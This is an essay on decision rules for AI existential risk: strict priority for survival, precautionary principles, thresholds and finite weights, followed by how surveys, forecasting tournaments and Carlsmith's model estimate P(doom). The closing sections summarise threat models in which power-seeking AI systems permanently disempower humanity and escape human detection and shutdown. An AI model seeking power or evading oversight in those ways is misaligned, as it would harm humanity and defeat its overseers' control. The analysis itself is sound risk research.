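Lawmakers and regulators have a looser tradition of putting catastrophe first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. Such principles don't specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is needed or how strong the response should be. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne observe that possible versions range from calling for a slight reduction in an activity that will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe to banning anything that might do some harm.

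They explain how Bartha and DesRoches used lexical expected utility in 2021 to make the principle precise. Each outcome has two utilities. The first, $u_1$, is $-1$ if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, $u_2$, is its ordinary utility. The expected value of $u_1$ for an option $a$ is therefore

$$EU_1(a) = -P(\text{catastrophe} \mid a).$$

Under a rule that puts survival first, a decision-maker should choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and use expected utility to break ties. If no option could lead to catastrophe, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility theory. It doesn't need a separate precautionary principle, because precaution follows from treating catastrophes as different in kind from other outcomes. The decision-maker still has to judge which outcomes are catastrophic.

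Bartha and DesRoches argue that people can often apply the model without precise probabilities. For example, the model recommends an AI design with no chance of catastrophe over one with some chance, however large or small that chance is.

Steel and Bartha extended the model in 2023, illustrating it with the coronavirus pandemic. In their version, the risk to be minimised is the long-run risk, so a measure that lowers the danger this year but raises it by more later wouldn't count as precautionary.

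Strict priority for avoiding catastrophe can still allow a government to divide its money among several dangers instead of spending it all on the largest. Every catastrophe has the same first utility of $-1$, so the model minimises the chance that any of them happens. Suppose a government has £10 billion for safety, AI carries a 5% risk and engineered pandemics carry a 3% risk. Each billion spent on AI safety cuts the remaining AI risk by a fifth, and each billion spent on pandemic defences cuts the remaining pandemic risk by a tenth. If the government spends everything on AI, the total risk is about 3.5%. If it splits the money equally, the total is 3.4%. The best division in whole billions is £7 billion for AI and £3 billion for pandemics, which gives 3.2%, because an eighth billion for AI would lower the risk by 0.21 percentage points, while the third billion for pandemics lowers it by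 0.24.

Under the model, the government can therefore accept a higher risk of one catastrophe to reduce the risk of another, but not to gain any other kind of benefit. If it could move money from schools to safety, it would have to keep doing so as long as each extra pound lowered the total risk even slightly.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne extend the model by allowing several ranks of catastrophe. For example, some people would regard locking up suspects without a conviction as a catastrophe that nothing could justify, while others would accept it if it might prevent a terrorist attack. Someone applying the model to AI would have to decide whether extinction and permanent totalitarian rule belong in the same rank. Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% but raises the risk of permanent totalitarian rule from 1% to 3%. If both count equally as existential catastrophes, the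 total risk rises from 6% to 7%, and someone following the model would reject the project. If extinction ranks first, they would approve it.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom meant his maxipok rule (maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe) for people acting out of impartial concern, and even for them he didn't offer it as a strict rule to pursue survival and ignore everything else. A commenter in the discussion at *Against Maxipok* quotes him as writing, "At best, maxipok is a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion."

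Bostrom's main argument for strict priority supports only giving survival a very heavy weight. *Astronomical Waste* would accept a delay of up to ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. A delay of 20 million years would therefore be too long for the same reduction, whereas strict priority would accept a delay of any length to avoid an existential catastrophe.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) helps to show when the rule of thumb works. Let $P_x$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take action $x$, and let $K_x$ be the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities for a baseline in which we waste whatever time or money we had. The gain from $x$ is then

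$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving world better. Maxipok includes only the first, so it is a good guide when our actions can't change $K$ much.

In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the first term, the gain from better survival odds, is $+1$, and the second, the loss from a less valuable future, is $-5$. Under Maxipok, the world government is the right choice, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

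Bostrom recognised that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He suggested that they might, because all civilisations that are good enough could converge on the best path over time. Forethought doubts this, because a permanent dictator, for example, could create almost any kind of society and might avoid learning what is morally valuable to prevent a change of heart. Futures could also divide sharply if value had a ceiling and most surviving civilisations ended up close to it. Forethought finds this unconvincing too, partly because different groups might share out the future's resources and use them differently.

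A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that a rule of thumb can't be false and that we should judge maxipok by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. That seems right, but the two terms still matter for judging the advice. Forethought expects that particular values or distributions of power could become permanent when artificial general intelligence arrives. If so, decisions about how to build AI could change $K$ a lot, and maxipok would be less reliable for those decisions than for, say, decisions about deflecting asteroids.

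### The case for strict priority

The arguments so far favour giving survival a lot of weight. Someone who wants to rank it strictly first needs a stronger argument, which could go like this:

1. Nobody can reverse extinction.
2. Extinction ends everything else that people value.
3. Estimates of the risk are too uncertain to support fine trade-offs between survival and other benefits.
4. Therefore, no other benefit can justify any reduction in the chance of survival.

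The first premise is true, and it gives us a reason to keep our options open. Stefánsson discusses postponing a decision until better evidence arrives, or choosing an option that is easy to change later. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 30% risk, and a year of research would reveal which. Launching now carries a 15.5% risk. If a government waited a year, launched the system only if its risk turned out to be 1%, and otherwise accepted a 9.5% background risk, the overall risk would be about 5.3%.

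Ordinary expected utility already accounts for this advantage, so the advantage doesn't require giving survival strict priority. Irreversibility alone can't justify strict priority either, because an individual's death is also irreversible, and people accept some risk of death for $10.

The second premise is nearly true. Wild animals' lives might still have value after humans were gone, but human freedom, friendship and knowledge would end. Still, one thing can be necessary for another without being infinitely more important. You have to be alive to enjoy a holiday, but it isn't wrong to accept the small risk of flying to one. If everything we value depends on survival, an option's expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the surviving world, and halving either number halves the expected value. So even if we accept the premise, we still have to trade one off against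 the other, as in the world government calculation.

A defender could reply that extinction has an unusually clear boundary, because ten thousand survivors might rebuild a civilisation, which is impossible if nobody survives. This makes it reasonable to put extinction in its own category, but it doesn't determine how much importance to give extinction. Existential catastrophes that leave people alive also don't have such a clear boundary.

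The third premise has the most practical force. Stefánsson says that scientists can calculate the probability of an asteroid strike with good confidence, and that we can at least say the risk of climate catastrophe is no smaller than some known chance. He thinks that we arguably can't make even that kind of comparison for extinction from AI, and that experts would readily admit their figures are guesses. Bartha and DesRoches argue that people in such situations may have to act before anyone can work out the exact trade-offs, and that strict priority gives them a simple reason for precaution. Steel and Bartha similarly think strict priority may be a good enough approximation, and may lead to better results in practice than a calculation that needs precise probabilities.

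Strict priority works well when one option is clearly safer. When options are close, it depends more on precise estimates than a weighted sum does. In the table, strict priority favours waiting ten years because that gives a 98.5% chance of survival. If safety work stalled and the transition risk stayed at 5%, waiting would give a 94.1% chance, and strict priority would favour building now. The government that valued a percentage point of survival at 5 points would build now in either case. So a decision-maker who can't estimate how quickly safety work will progress can't apply strict priority to this choice.

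A cautious government without any probabilities to go on might use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But humanity could go extinct with or without AI, so every option has the same worst outcome and the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) uses the proposal to slow AI research as an example of a decision under great uncertainty, since slowing down might help prevent extinction or might delay large improvements to millions of lives. He proves that certain precautionary rules conflict with other plausible principles of choice even under such uncertainty.

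The three premises justify giving survival heavy weight, and sometimes adopting a simple rule that people can use under pressure. They don't show that no benefit could justify any extra risk.

Strict priority may be appealing partly because it implies that no amount of wealth could justify, say, a 10% risk of extinction. Jones's model allows for this without giving up continuity. With $\gamma$ at 3, his planner would accept a 2% risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption, but no risk above 2.6%. Someone who refuses the 10% gamble but would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk to end poverty should prefer a model like this to strict priority.

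### When strict priority requires building

Never building has the lowest chance of survival in the table, so a government that ranks survival first has to rank that option last. If the only choice were between building now and never building, the government would have to build now, even if it expected AI to make most people's lives somewhat worse, as long as this fell short of an existential catastrophe.

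Halving the estimate of background risk to 0.05% a year would make never building AI slightly safer than building it now. The same government would then be required to forbid AI rather than build it, even though the estimate is uncertain and even if AI would cure most diseases.

Strict priority can also limit how long people may wait. In the worked example, waiting stops improving humanity's chance of survival after about 11 years. The government would then have to launch the AI, even if most people wanted more time to decide what kind of future to pursue.

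Many statements of the precautionary principle focus on new activities. The 1998 Wingspread version, for example, applies when "an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". By contrast, Bartha and DesRoches's model treats doing nothing as another option with its own probability of catastrophe.

Unlike strict priority for survival, the survival condition never requires anyone to build advanced AI. If a developer's safety work is slipping but a careless rival would do worse, the pace clause requires the developer to stand aside, whereas strict priority would require it to build.

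## Whether strict priority for survival gives consistent advice

When the government compared AI policies, the two ten-year waits tied at 98.5% only because the example assumed that banning today's AI tools wouldn't affect survival. A real ban would affect it at least slightly, for instance by depriving safety researchers of useful software. Exact ties almost never occur, so a government that gave survival strict priority would almost never consider any other benefit.

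Suppose one plan gives humanity a 98.5% chance of survival and includes a cure for ageing, while another gives a 98.5000001% chance and no cure. The difference is one in a billion, yet strict priority requires giving up the cure. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight deaths on average, far fewer than the cure would prevent. The expected loss is much larger if we count future people, but a cure would help many of them too.

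The blog post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* gives a similar example. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that helping the poorest class should have lexical priority over helping wealthier people. On that view, you can't take a penny from the poor even to produce $1 trillion for the middle class.

### Treating small differences as ties

An obvious repair is to ignore small differences. Suppose a government treats any difference in survival below 0.3 percentage points as a tie and then chooses the plan with the greater benefit. It has three plans for launching an AI system, and shorter testing brings the benefits sooner:

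| Plan | Chance of survival | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A: twelve months of final tests | 95.0% | 100 |
| B: eight months | 94.8% | 110 |
| C: four months | 94.6% | 120 |

A and B differ by 0.2 points, so they count as tied, and the government prefers B for its greater benefit. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.4 points, which is too much to ignore, so it prefers A to C. Whichever plan the government picks, it prefers another one.

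This is a practical problem as well as a logical one. If officials compare two plans and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda makes the decision. The rule therefore lacks what Stewart calls "path independence", the property that the order of consideration doesn't affect the final choice. The government could also lose money indefinitely. It should be willing to pay, say, £1 million to switch from A to B, another million to switch to C, and a third to switch back to A. It would then have its original plan, £3 million less, and the same reasons to repeat the switches.

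Small losses can also add up when the choices don't form a cycle. If the government compares each plan only with the last one, it can keep cutting the tests as long as each cut lowers the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points and brings some benefit. After 23 cuts, the chance of survival is 90.4%, slightly below the 90.5% for never building AI.

The government could instead compare every plan with the safest one available. Only A and B are within 0.3 points of the safest plan, so it chooses B. But if A becomes unavailable, B is the safest plan left, C is within 0.3 points of it, and the government switches to C. This breaks a standard principle of choice that Stewart describes, under which an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed. A company that wanted C could get it by preventing anyone from carrying out A.

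Fixed bands avoid both problems. If every chance of survival from 94.7% to 95.0% counts as equal, B beats A, and both beat C whatever other plans are available. But the government would then have to choose a plan with a 94.71% chance over one with a 94.69% chance, no matter how much good the second plan did, even though it ignores larger differences within a band.

### Lee-Stronach's defence

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2020) defends theories with lexical priorities against the charge that they lead to unacceptable decisions under risk. The charge includes three problems, called permissiveness, risk and agglomeration.

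A doctor who treats death as infinitely bad is allowed to choose the most dangerous drug, which is the problem of permissiveness. Ordered lists of expected values solve this problem but not the problem of risk. Smith illustrates the problem of risk with a drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, when the trip has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. If lives have strict priority over headaches, you have to stay at home, however many headaches the painkillers would cure.

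Lee-Stronach's solution is to let the decision-maker ignore any outcome whose probability is below a very low, or de minimis, threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, the drive is acceptable. He allows the threshold to vary with the moral stakes and with the time and resources available. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that many writers have repaired absolutist moral theories in this way.

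Agglomeration is the problem of small risks adding up. A regulator that ignores any risk of catastrophe below 1 in 5,000 could approve a thousand AI models, each with an independent risk of 1 in 10,000. Every approval would follow the rule, but together the models would carry a 9.5% chance that at least one causes a catastrophe.

De minimis thresholds have a more basic problem in AI policy. In the worked example, humanity faces a 9.5% risk over the century if nobody builds AI and a 1.5% risk even after a ten-year wait. Every option's risk is far above 1 in 5 million, so the threshold doesn't change what strict priority recommends. The government could apply the threshold to differences between options, but then the cycle returns. Or it could treat "extinction caused by the research into ageing" as a separate outcome with a probability of one in a billion and ignore it, but then the verdict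 depends on how the government divides up the outcomes.

### How to divide the outcomes

Smith shows how serious this dependence is with an example in which a friend takes a pill at random from a pile of 10 million. Ten of the pills are poisonous and the rest cure headaches. If "the friend takes a poisonous pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, well above the threshold of 1 in 5 million. If each poisonous pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the rule allows us to ignore all ten. If each harmless pill is also a separate outcome, every outcome is below the threshold, so none are left and the expected value is undefined.

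A developer could do the same with a 5% risk of catastrophe from AI. If it divided the catastrophe into 300,000 equally likely scenarios, each would have a probability of 1 in 6 million, and the developer could ignore them all.

To avoid ignoring every outcome, Lee-Stronach compares each outcome's probability with that of the action's most likely outcome, which is always kept. But Smith points out that the results still depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we keep the 5% catastrophe whole and divide success into 100 million equally likely versions, catastrophe becomes the most likely single outcome. Each version of success is less than one five-millionth as likely, so we ignore all of them and treat catastrophe as certain.

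Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, meaning that they would need special explanation, rather than outcomes that are improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need special explanation, but randomly picking the one poisonous pill from a pile would not, however large the pile. Dividing an outcome can't make all of its parts abnormal, because at least one part must be as normal as the whole. Smith proves that once outcomes are divided finely enough, dividing them further makes no difference.

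He admits that an outcome can be both abnormal and highly probable, so his rule could permit someone to ignore a likely disaster. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high and leaves the full problem for later. The proposal would also be hard to apply to superintelligence. MIRI's researchers expect extinction from present methods, so they would think survival is the outcome that needs explaining. A developer who trusts its safety tests would think extinction is, and there have been no previous launches to show what is normal.

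### Stefánsson's trilemma

A better threshold may not solve these problems. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) argues that strict priority always leads to one of three bad results: the smallest possible differences have extreme consequences, choices can go in cycles, or in some situations no option is permissible. He argues this for both degrees of harm and probabilities.

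His example of extreme sensitivity to harm is a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. It counts $x$ patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, and its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most $x-1$. The economic gain seems worth that, so the government is about to decide against a lockdown. Then the least trustworthy expert predicts $x$ patients. If there is any chance he's right, no economic gain can justify avoiding a lockdown, even though his prediction is only one patient above the others' maximum.

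Existential catastrophes that people survive have a similar boundary. Suppose an existential catastrophe means permanently losing at least 95% of humanity's prospects. If an AI project could at worst lose 94%, some benefit might be large enough to justify it. If an adviser then finds a one-in-a-trillion chance that the project loses 95%, and not building it carries no such chance, strict priority implies that no benefit is large enough. Stefánsson accepts for the sake of argument that extinction is different in kind from near-extinction, so this version of the problem may not apply to extinction.

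Strict priority for reducing the probability of extinction does give consistent advice, but that advice would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider. Before the European physics laboratory CERN started the collider in 2008, critics including the biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed lawsuits against the project. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, even though it could not be 100% certain that the experiment was safe. Under strict priority, any extra chance of extinction would have been enough to stop the experiment, whatever physicists might learn from it. Ignoring risks below a de minimis threshold would still let a tiny change in probability decide the matter. If the limit is one in a million and CERN's estimate is just below it, one more dissenting professor could push the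 estimate over.

The same could happen to an AI regulator that adds up the dangers its reviewers find. The last reviewer might raise the estimate by one in a trillion, which would make a cure for cancer irrelevant to the decision.

Many laws also have sharp limits without being incoherent. For example, a driver commits an offence at 71 miles per hour but not at 70. Lawmakers defend that limit as a convenient line, not as a point where an extra mile per hour becomes more important than anything else. The comparison therefore supports a sharp limit on AI risk for administrative reasons, which is a weaker claim than strict priority.

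Someone who dislikes sharp limits can make the threshold vague, as the word "bald" is vague about the number of hairs. But a vague threshold can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction is clearly negligible and a 1 in 1,000 risk clearly isn't. A developer offers a series of AI upgrades, each of which makes everyone richer and adds another 1 in 10 million to the risk. If such a small addition can never turn a negligible risk into a serious one, the government should accept every upgrade. After about 10,000 upgrades, the risk reaches 1 in 1,000. The original system is then better than the final one, because no amount of wealth can make up for a serious risk of extinction. So the government should prefer each system to the one before it, but also prefer the original to the last.

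We could try to stop the cycle by saying that somewhere in the series it becomes unclear whether the risk is still negligible, but the government would still have to decide whether to accept the upgrade at that point. If it may either accept the upgrade or keep the existing system, it can still go round the cycle. If it may do neither, it has no permissible option, because refusing the upgrade means keeping the existing system. If it is unclear what the government may do, we still don't know how it should choose.

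Strict priority with no threshold doesn't lead to cycles or paralysis, and Stefánsson suspects that its defenders would accept the extreme sensitivity. He also agrees with them that the rule may be a good enough approximation in practice, because his examples rely on unusually exact predictions and unusual sets of options. That seems right for a single choice, such as one between a 95% and a 98.5% chance of survival. The argument is less reassuring for AI development, where companies release a series of slightly stronger models, much like the upgrades in the example.

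### Peterson's impossibility results

The philosopher Peterson started a related line of criticism in 2006, arguing that precautionary rules conflict with other principles of rational choice. Stewart restates and extends Peterson's two results.

Under the precautionary rule in the first result, we should choose the option less likely to lead to catastrophe, and options equally likely to do so are equally good. This conflicts with the principle that, other things being equal, an option is better if a bad outcome is less likely. Suppose extinction and permanent totalitarianism are both catastrophes, but extinction is worse. One AI project carries a 1% risk of extinction and a 4% risk of totalitarianism, and another carries a 4% risk of extinction and a 1% risk of totalitarianism. Both have a 5% risk of catastrophe, so the precautionary rule makes them equally good, even though the first is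 clearly better.

This result doesn't refute strict priority, which doesn't treat such options as equally good. It breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility, which favours the project with less risk of extinction. Stewart notes that supporters of precaution may want to use other considerations when risks are equal.

Peterson's second result concerns a weaker rule, which applies only when the catastrophes are equally bad, their probabilities aren't negligible and one option is sufficiently more likely to cause catastrophe. Peterson showed that even this rule is inconsistent with the principle that a better chance of a good outcome can make up for some non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe.

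Critics, including Boyer-Kassem, replied that Peterson assumed too much. People often can't say which of two events is more likely, a situation known as deep uncertainty. They may also be unable to rank outcomes. For instance, someone might think that a rich society run by AI is neither better nor worse than a poorer one run by people, and that the two aren't equally good either. Stewart's versions therefore don't require that people can compare every pair of probabilities or outcomes, only that they regard some options as acceptable and others as not.

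The trade-off principle can be weaker too. Stewart needs only one case in which an option with a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe is acceptable. If a government would ever accept, say, a 6% risk over a 4% risk because the riskier project would cure most diseases, it can't consistently follow a precautionary rule that treats that difference as enough to rule out the riskier option. This also answers Steel's objection that any precise account of how much benefit offsets a given risk would be arbitrary, since the conflict arises without one.

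The extended impossibility result is less damaging than it sounds, because someone who gives survival strict priority already rejects all such trades and so can consistently reject Stewart's principle. However, they can't call their rule moderate. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves both possibility and impossibility results for theories that forbid certain acts regardless of the good they do, and argues that critics have conflated different types of theory.

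Stewart also describes a rule that reverses the order, with trade-offs first and precaution second. A decision-maker starts with a range of plausible probabilities and keeps each option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. From those options, the decision-maker chooses the one whose lowest expected utility across that range is highest.

| Option | Expected utility if AI is fairly safe | Expected utility if AI is dangerous |
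|---|---|---|
| Build now | 99 | 70 |
| Wait ten years | 90 | 87 |
| Never build | 45 | 45 |

In this hypothetical case, never building isn't the best option on either estimate, so the rule eliminates it. The worst result is 70 for building now and 87 for waiting, so the government waits. The rule is cautious, but it doesn't let every small risk determine the choice. It doesn't put survival first, though, and as Stewart says, committed supporters of precaution may prefer the opposite order.

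### Limiting the total risk

The thresholds that failed to control small steps each covered a single decision. A government could instead limit the risk of a whole plan. In the testing example, it could let the chance of survival fall by at most 0.3 percentage points from a fixed starting point of 95.0%. B would then be acceptable and C would not, even if A later became unavailable. The series of 23 cuts would end after the first.

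A total limit also deals with the case of the thousand AI models. If the regulator allows a combined risk of 1%, it can approve about 100 models at 1 in 10,000 each and must then stop. But such a limit is hard to administer. Stefánsson describes a similar case in which a precautionary rule allows each chemical in a set but not all of them together. To apply such a rule safely, he says, a risk manager would have to foresee all future decisions and remember all past ones. An AI regulator would also have to decide which companies get a share of the limit, since the first hundred models could use it up.

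The period also has to be long enough. If the regulator allows a new 1% risk every decade, the total risk over a thousand years is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. If the allowance starts at 1% and halves each decade, the total never exceeds 2%.

It is harder to say whether past risks should count once humanity has survived them. They no longer threaten anyone, so a regulator that looks only ahead would restore the full allowance after each safe launch, and the allowance would then not limit the total risk across launches. The rule works only if the regulator commits to a plan in advance and keeps to it even after several safe launches.

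### A very large finite weight

Giving survival a heavy weight and adding it to other benefits avoids cycles, because every option gets a single score. In the testing example, each cut lowers the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points and adds 10 points of benefit, so the break-even weight is 50 points of benefit per percentage point of survival. At a weight of 100, A scores 9,600, B 9,590 and C 9,580. The government chooses A, and would reject the 23 cuts whether it considered them separately or together. It would still accept the cure for ageing, because a one-in-a-billion drop in the chance of survival lowers the score by only 0.00001 points.

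The usual objection to any finite weight is that enough wealth could justify a large risk of extinction. A ceiling on the value of wealth prevents this, as it does for Jones's planner. If the combined value of all other benefits can never exceed 1,000 points, then at a weight of 100 points per percentage point of survival, nothing can justify losing more than ten percentage points. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) similarly argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that moral absolutism can answer its critics by using orthodox expected utility theory.

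Someone still has to choose how much weight to give survival, and an enormous weight brings back part of the original problem. In *Astronomical Waste*, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth a delay of ten million years. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion increase is worth delaying everything else by a year.

Giving survival a finite weight seems the most defensible of these rules as an account of how much survival matters. A limit on total risk is easier to enforce, because a regulator doesn't have to put a value on every benefit of AI, and its abrupt cutoff is tolerable in a rule of thumb. Strict priority is consistent only if every difference in the chance of survival counts, however small, and then its supporters have to give up the cure for ageing.

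The survival condition also needs some tolerance, since nobody can credibly show a gain of one in a billion. Whether that tolerance is safe depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose outsiders can detect only differences of at least 0.3 points. All 23 cuts in testing would go through if critics had to show that each one was harmful, but none would if developers had to show that each one improved survival.

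## How the chances of survival are estimated

A developer with the burden of proof has to estimate humanity's chance of survival if the developer builds advanced AI under a stated policy, such as a safety standard that binds every company, and the chance if it doesn't build. If the comparison is with building later, the developer also has to estimate how fast safety is progressing.

Most published estimates cover only the danger from building AI, and many omit their policy assumptions. People usually call such an estimate P(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

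Suppose an expert thinks that AI would carry a 4% risk under strict rules and a 16% risk in a race between companies, and that strict rules and a race are equally likely. Her P(doom) is 10%, although neither policy carries a 10% risk. If she then decides there is only a 50% chance that anyone will build powerful AI, her P(doom) falls to 5%, even though building it is as dangerous as before. A government choosing between the policies needs the separate risk estimates of 4% and 16%.

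A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasts surely assume that governments will ban or seriously curb the technology. Anyone who cites those forecasts as a reason not to regulate AI is therefore relying on the regulation they oppose.

Pairs of estimates would be more useful. If an expert puts the risk at 50% for a launch today and 40% after a year of safety work, the implied rate of safety progress is 20% a year. Gan estimated that rate from a pair of judgments like this.

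### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, published its fourth survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

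The survey's general question about catastrophe was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

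The question specifies no policy or deadline. Even if we treat the answers as transition risks anyway, the choice of average matters. In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe over the century is 9.5% if nobody builds AI. A project with the median risk of 10% is almost as good as never building, while one with the mean risk of 18.3% is clearly worse. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a few very high answers add a lot to the expected risk.

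Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording of the extinction question in the 2023 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method is. We can't tell how much a different wording would change the extinction answers, but wording had a large effect elsewhere in the latest survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

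The sample has problems too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were also nearly two years old when they were published. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI development went more slowly. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions, so we can't measure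 any change.

Some surveys do ask for estimates under a stated policy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The survey adapted the AI Impacts question to ask about "unimpeded" AI development. The median answer was about 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. The 89 participants had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts or the public think. The 20-point rise over a single event suggests that many participants were not confident in their first estimate.

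*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a stronger design. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can usually revise their answers after seeing the group's. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual above 10%. But they counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, so humanity could easily survive all 18 catastrophes. The study also covers only one policy, and the survival condition needs figures for at least two.

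### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by recruiting people with records of accurate prediction and giving them reasons to think hard. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran one in 2022 with experts and superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates stayed far apart.

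Forecasters who have a good record on elections and wars may not do as well on superintelligence. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to learn from the forecasts or to score the forecasters who had wrongly given it a low probability. Experts have no record on this kind of question either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same point about forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, which can at least be checked.

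The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that includes questions with nearer deadlines. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this much smaller disaster, although in 2022 they had been far less worried about extinction. One explanation is that they expect accidents but also expect people to respond to them.

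We can't get a survival figure from these answers, because an event that kills 50 people is weak evidence about one that kills eight billion. But FRI can check forecasts like these to find out which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Good calibration would be some reason to trust the same people more on extinction, though not much if extinction depends on abilities that no current system has.

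### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Instead of asking for one number, we can break a catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2022 report on AI systems that seek power. His probabilities for 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps hold, were:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan and act are possible and affordable | 65% |
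| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Critics can see exactly which step they dispute, but small changes to several steps can greatly change the result. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases the product from 5% to 12%.

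The first two steps concern whether anyone will be able and willing to build such systems. If we assume both, the probabilities of the remaining four steps multiply to about 10%. This figure is closer to the one required for the survival condition, because a developer about to build a system can't include the chance that nobody will build one.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead how humanity might survive. Their model has four layers of safety:

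1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If $f_i$ is the chance that layer $i$ fails given that every earlier layer has failed, then

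$$P(\text{doom}) = f_1 f_2 f_3 f_4.$$

If each of the four layers has a 90% chance of failing, the probability of doom within a few thousand years is $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. If each has a 50% chance, the probability is about 6%. "Doom" here includes near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices.

Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of numbers. Their "alignment fan" is most hopeful about AI's goals, and their "cultural plateau fan" about a ban. Scientific barriers and bans both prevent extremely powerful AI from existing, so multiplying only the last two failure rates gives the risk if someone builds it:

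| Person | Overall P(doom) | Risk if extremely powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (each layer fails 10% of the time) | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist (50%) | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist (90%) | 65.6% | 81% |

The moderate optimist's 6% sounds lower than the 9.5% background risk in the worked example, but the 25% is far above it. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues say that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant for decisions than their overall figure. It is clearly more relevant for the survival condition, because a government deciding whether to ban AI research shouldn't treat its own ban as a matter of chance.

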